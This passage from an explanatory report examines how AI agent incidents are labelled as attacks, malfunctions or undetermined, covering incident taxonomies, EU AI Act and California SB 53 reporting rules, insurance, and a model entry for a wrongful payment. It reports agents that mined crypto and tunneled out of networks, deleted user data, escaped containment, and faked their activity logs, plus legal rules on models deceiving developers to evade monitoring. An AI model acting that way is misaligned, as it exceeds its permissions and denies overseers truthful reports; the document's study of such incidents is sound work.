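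This distinction is useful for cases such as the deletion of Summer Yue's emails. AI Investigations points out that the usual explanation, compaction, is Yue's reconstruction and that nobody else has examined the original run. Re-runs with another model show only that compaction could have been the cause, so a careful coder would record it as a potential cause. The scheme doesn't make the same distinction for intent, because it covers only technical failures, such as insufficient training data.

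Coders often have little evidence to use. Ezell and colleagues note that existing databases are voluntary and usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. A cause listed as known in a public database may therefore only be one that a journalist reported confidently.

The OECD's definition of an incident covers the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to harm. Harm to property is enough, so the 48,000-euro payment would qualify regardless of who wrote the email. If the bank had stopped the transfer in time, the event would have been a hazard instead.

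The monitor's entries are less reliable than its definition. OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* summarises the ROME case correctly, but its AI-generated explanation of why the case counts as an incident or hazard never mentions ROME. It describes a wrongful-death lawsuit, AI-powered toys and failures at Amazon's cloud division instead. Anyone using the monitor to count incidents should read the entries before relying on them. The OECD also has a voluntary reporting framework with 29 criteria, but according to AI Investigations, it does not explain how to establish the facts that go into a report.

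Like the scheme that Trend Micro describes, the causal taxonomy in MIT's AI Risk Repository has fields for who caused the harm, intent and timing. In MIT's version, all three fields, including intent, can be set to "other" for unclear cases. For the payment, the first two values depend on who wrote the email. A forgery suggests "human" and "intentional", while a clerk's mistake combined with a lost rule suggests "AI" and "unintentional". Until the company knows who wrote the email, it can accurately enter "other" in both fields, but a reader would learn almost nothing from those entries.

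VERIS works better here. It describes an incident by its actors, their actions, the assets affected and the damage, and it allows "unknown" as a value for the actor, the motive and the action. An incident can have several actions, so the company could record the lost telephone rule as an error of the type "malfunction", list the email's author as unknown, and add a "social" action, VERIS's term for deceiving people, only if it found evidence of forgery. It would have to be careful with the damage field, because "fraudulent transaction" may seem to fit a wrong payment even when fraud hasn't been established.

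### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act applies to companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those used for recruitment or credit scoring. Both attacks and malfunctions can count as serious incidents under the Act. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment.

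The provider has to report once it has established a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It doesn't need to know whether an attacker caused the system's behaviour. AI Investigations gives the maximum time as 15 days in most cases, 10 after a death, and two for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure. If the provider can't complete its report in time, it can file an incomplete one and finish it later.

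Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This preserves the state an investigator would need for a re-run.

A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) dates the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 to 26 September 2025. According to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*, the draft's examples of an incident or malfunction include misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. "Unexpected behaviour" is a good description for a first report because it is true whether or not somebody provoked the behaviour.

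The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gives August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73, but it predates the Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), the obligations for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. These dates may not apply to Article 73, which is in a different chapter from the main high-risk requirements. Meghnagi and colleagues, who wrote after the change, still present it as a development of 2026. A provider should check the amended text before relying on the later dates.

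Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets a separate rule for the largest general-purpose models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes it as requiring providers of models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The Commission has stated that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for providers to choose a cause that makes them look better.

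Companies that sign the code of practice for these models also have to describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause. They must update their report on an unresolved incident at least every four weeks, so they can leave the cause open for a time. Ezell and colleagues observed in 2025, while the code was still a draft, that the EU had not explained how to do a root cause analysis or what information to use. Without such guidance, a company could meet the requirement by guessing at the cause.

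OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Act required this but that future incidents may not be reportable. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety and security practices, according to the summary in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

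The company in the payment example would probably owe no report under the AI Act, because paying supplier invoices is not one of the high-risk uses. Other laws may still require one. Meghnagi and colleagues mention NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law, and DORA, its counterpart for finance, which can both require notification when an AI incident disrupts important services.

### Critical safety incidents in California

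SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of the most capable models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) describes three kinds of reportable incident, and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, add a fourth:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
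- A catastrophic risk causes harm. Arnold and Llerena put the top of the scale at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. An evaluation designed to provoke such deception does not count.

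How the law applies therefore depends partly on the cause. Theft of the weights implies an intruder, while loss of control and deception concern the model's own behaviour. If an agent injured someone and the developer didn't know whether an attacker had steered it, the developer might also be unsure whether it had "lost control" of the agent. It would be sensible to report the injury and leave the cause open, but the law includes no instruction to do so.

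Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so only the rule on deception could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena found each of its conditions uncertain. They argue that lawmakers have the order backwards, because a developer often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or what that implies about risk, without the information that a report is supposed to produce.

Mission Local (2026) reports that Jonathan Snow, of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI's full report and METR's investigation came out 16 days later, and METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This finding makes deception of the developer considerably more plausible, although the state could still decide that the incident did not show a materially increased catastrophic risk. An office that decides early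 that an incident falls below the threshold should review that decision when new evidence arrives.

According to the statute as Counsel Stack reproduces it, a report to the state needs only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The report does not have to give a cause. The developer has 15 days from discovery to report, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If OpenAI's discovery on 20 July had started the 15-day period, a report would have been due on 4 August, three weeks before the company published its full account.

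A developer that learns more "may" file an amended report but doesn't have to, so a first guess could remain on file after the developer knows it is wrong. From 1 January 2027, the emergency office must publish a yearly report with anonymised totals. Those totals cannot reliably separate attacks from malfunctions unless the office collects more than the four required items.

New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way California does, so their laws have the same gap. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including wider incident reporting, by 16 November. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a simple initial notice, then a thorough report once the developer has dealt with the incident. That would work well when the cause is undetermined, provided the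 second report is compulsory.

### Insurance against fraud

An insurer may care a great deal about who wrote the supplier's email, because crime insurance commonly covers money lost to fraud, and a clerk's careless message isn't fraud.

An insurance policy may not cover a loss even when fraud is certain. In 2013 somebody posing as a supplier asked the American oil company Apache to pay future invoices into a new bank account, then emailed a letter on what looked like the supplier's letterhead. An Apache employee called the number on the letter to check the request and accepted the change. Apache lost about 2.4 million dollars that it could not recover. Its policy covered transfers that someone fraudulently caused by using a computer, but a federal appeals court decided in 2016 that this didn't include Apache's loss, because the email was only incidental to payments that Apache had authorised.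 Two years later, a different appeals court required an insurer to pay American Tooling Center, a manufacturer that had also sent money to someone impersonating its supplier.

Under a clause like Apache's, the company would first have to show fraud, which it can't do when it puts the probability of forgery between 10 and 41 percent. If the clerk did write the email, the company would need insurance against errors or software failures, which it may not have bought. It should notify the insurer under every part of its cover that might apply and describe the cause as undetermined. Claiming fraud might speed up the payment, but if the clerk later confirmed writing the email, the company would have made a false statement to its insurer.

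### What a wrong label does

A wrong label can keep the company from repairing the agent or acting against the fraudster, and it also misleads people outside the company. If the company files a malfunction as an attack, others with the same agent won't find the case when they search a database for incidents involving lost instructions. If it files an attack as a malfunction, the supplier's other customers get no warning, and their banks have no reason to look for the account number the fraudster used.

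Wrong labels also distort the statistics. Suppose a database contains 100 incidents. Investigators have shown that 20 were attacks and 50 were malfunctions, and the other 30 are undetermined.

| What the database does with the 30 | Reported share of attacks |
|---|---|
| Files them as attacks | 50% |
| Files them as malfunctions | 20% |
| Leaves them out | 29% |
| Reports them separately | Between 20% and 50% |

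The 29 percent figure is right only if attacks are as common among the undetermined cases as among the others, which is doubtful because skilled attackers leave less evidence, so their attacks are more likely to end up in the undetermined group. Only the last row shows how much is unknown.

Changes over time can mislead even more. Suppose the database records every undetermined case as an attack. The next year brings an identical set of 100 incidents, but better logs let investigators resolve the 30 that would otherwise be undetermined as six attacks and 24 malfunctions. The reported share of attacks falls from 50 to 26 percent, and someone would probably credit a new defence, although agents and attackers behaved exactly as before.

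Incident records also miss failures that nobody discloses. When KQED wrote about the Hugging Face break-in in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic among the leading developers had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models. KQED noted that the others' silence did not mean they had had no such failures. A database that counts incidents by company will therefore make companies look more dangerous if they disclose more.

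### Who gains from each label

An operator often has good reason to prefer to call an incident an attack. Customers tend to forgive a company that criminals deceived more readily than one whose software lost their money, and fraud insurance may pay. But some operators will find it more convenient to call the incident a software fault, because a break-in raises awkward questions about security and may legally require the company to disclose a data breach, as it can under California law.

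"User error" appeals to operators and developers because it moves the blame to someone else. If an employee told the agent to "deal with the overdue invoices", the operator can blame the vague instruction for the payment, and the developer can blame the operator's setup. Both may be partly right, but the record should still show that the agent had a rule about telephoning and that the rule disappeared. Outsiders also have an interest in how incidents are classified, such as a firm that sells injection filters and benefits from a higher count of attacks, or a campaigner who warns about uncontrollable AI and benefits from a higher count of malfunctions.

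Independent review helps only if the reviewers can examine questions that embarrass the company. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and repaired the problem. They could therefore establish what the agents did but not judge the company's part in the incident. Their review also covered only 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May.

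Many incidents get no outside review. AI Investigations has published three case files on incidents with AI agents, including the Replit deletion and the one involving Yue's emails. It found no published investigation of those two, and it found that nobody could reliably identify who was running the agent in the third.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) supports having companies manage their own risks while public bodies check their claims. An open letter that Uuk describes demands similar checks from the EU, arguing that the AI Act's strictest duties still rest on what providers declare about themselves. The legal basis for such checks is growing slowly. Moses notes that one new Californian law creates a voluntary group of state-approved auditors and another requires AI auditors to register from 2029, but neither requires developers to be audited.

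A reviewer can check a random sample of cases instead of reopening all of them. Suppose a large operator has labelled 500 incidents as attacks. The reviewer reads the underlying records for 50 of them and finds no real evidence of an attacker in 10. About a fifth of all 500 labels are then probably unsupported, though the share could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 11 to 33 percent. The reviewer should be able to change a label to "undetermined". The reviewer should also choose the sample, because the operator would naturally offer its best-documented cases.

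Reviewers should also avoid punishing companies for disclosing problems they find themselves. For this reason, Arnold and Llerena recommend letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. Outsiders can't then check individual cases, so this works best for minor incidents.

### A model entry for the payment

This entry assumes that the company did not keep the email's headers and has no record of the sender's domain. The dates are invented. A version for a public database would leave out the names of the supplier and the clerk but keep every other field, including the one that lists the missing evidence.

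| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 1, filed on 20 November 2026 |
| What happened | On 12 October 2026 the accounts agent paid 48,000 euros to a new account. An email had given the account as the supplier's. Nobody telephoned the supplier first, although the agent's instructions required it. |
| Harm | The supplier did not receive the money, and the bank has not recovered it. |
| Cause | Undetermined. The evidence does not separate a malfunction alone from an attack and a malfunction together. |
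| Very probable factor | Compaction removed the telephone rule. The agent paid without calling in 14 of 40 re-runs as recorded, and in 1 of 40 with the rule restored. |
| Possible factor | A fraudster wrote the email. Estimated probability: 10 to 41 percent, depending on how common such fraud is. |
| Intent of the email's author | Unknown |
| Evidence lost for good | The email's headers. The company could have kept them and now does. |
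| Evidence still to come | A reply from the clerk who may have written the email, and the name of the account's owner from the receiving bank |
| Precautions, not findings | The company blocked the sender, warned the supplier, held payments to other recently changed accounts and stored the telephone rule where compaction cannot remove it. |
| Who knows | The bank, the supplier and the insurer, all of whom received the cause as "undetermined" |
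| What would change this entry | Confirmation or denial from the clerk, the account owner's name, or the same account number in an email from an unrelated supplier |
| Next review | 15 January 2027, or within two working days of new evidence. The reviewer is an auditor who does not run the agent. |
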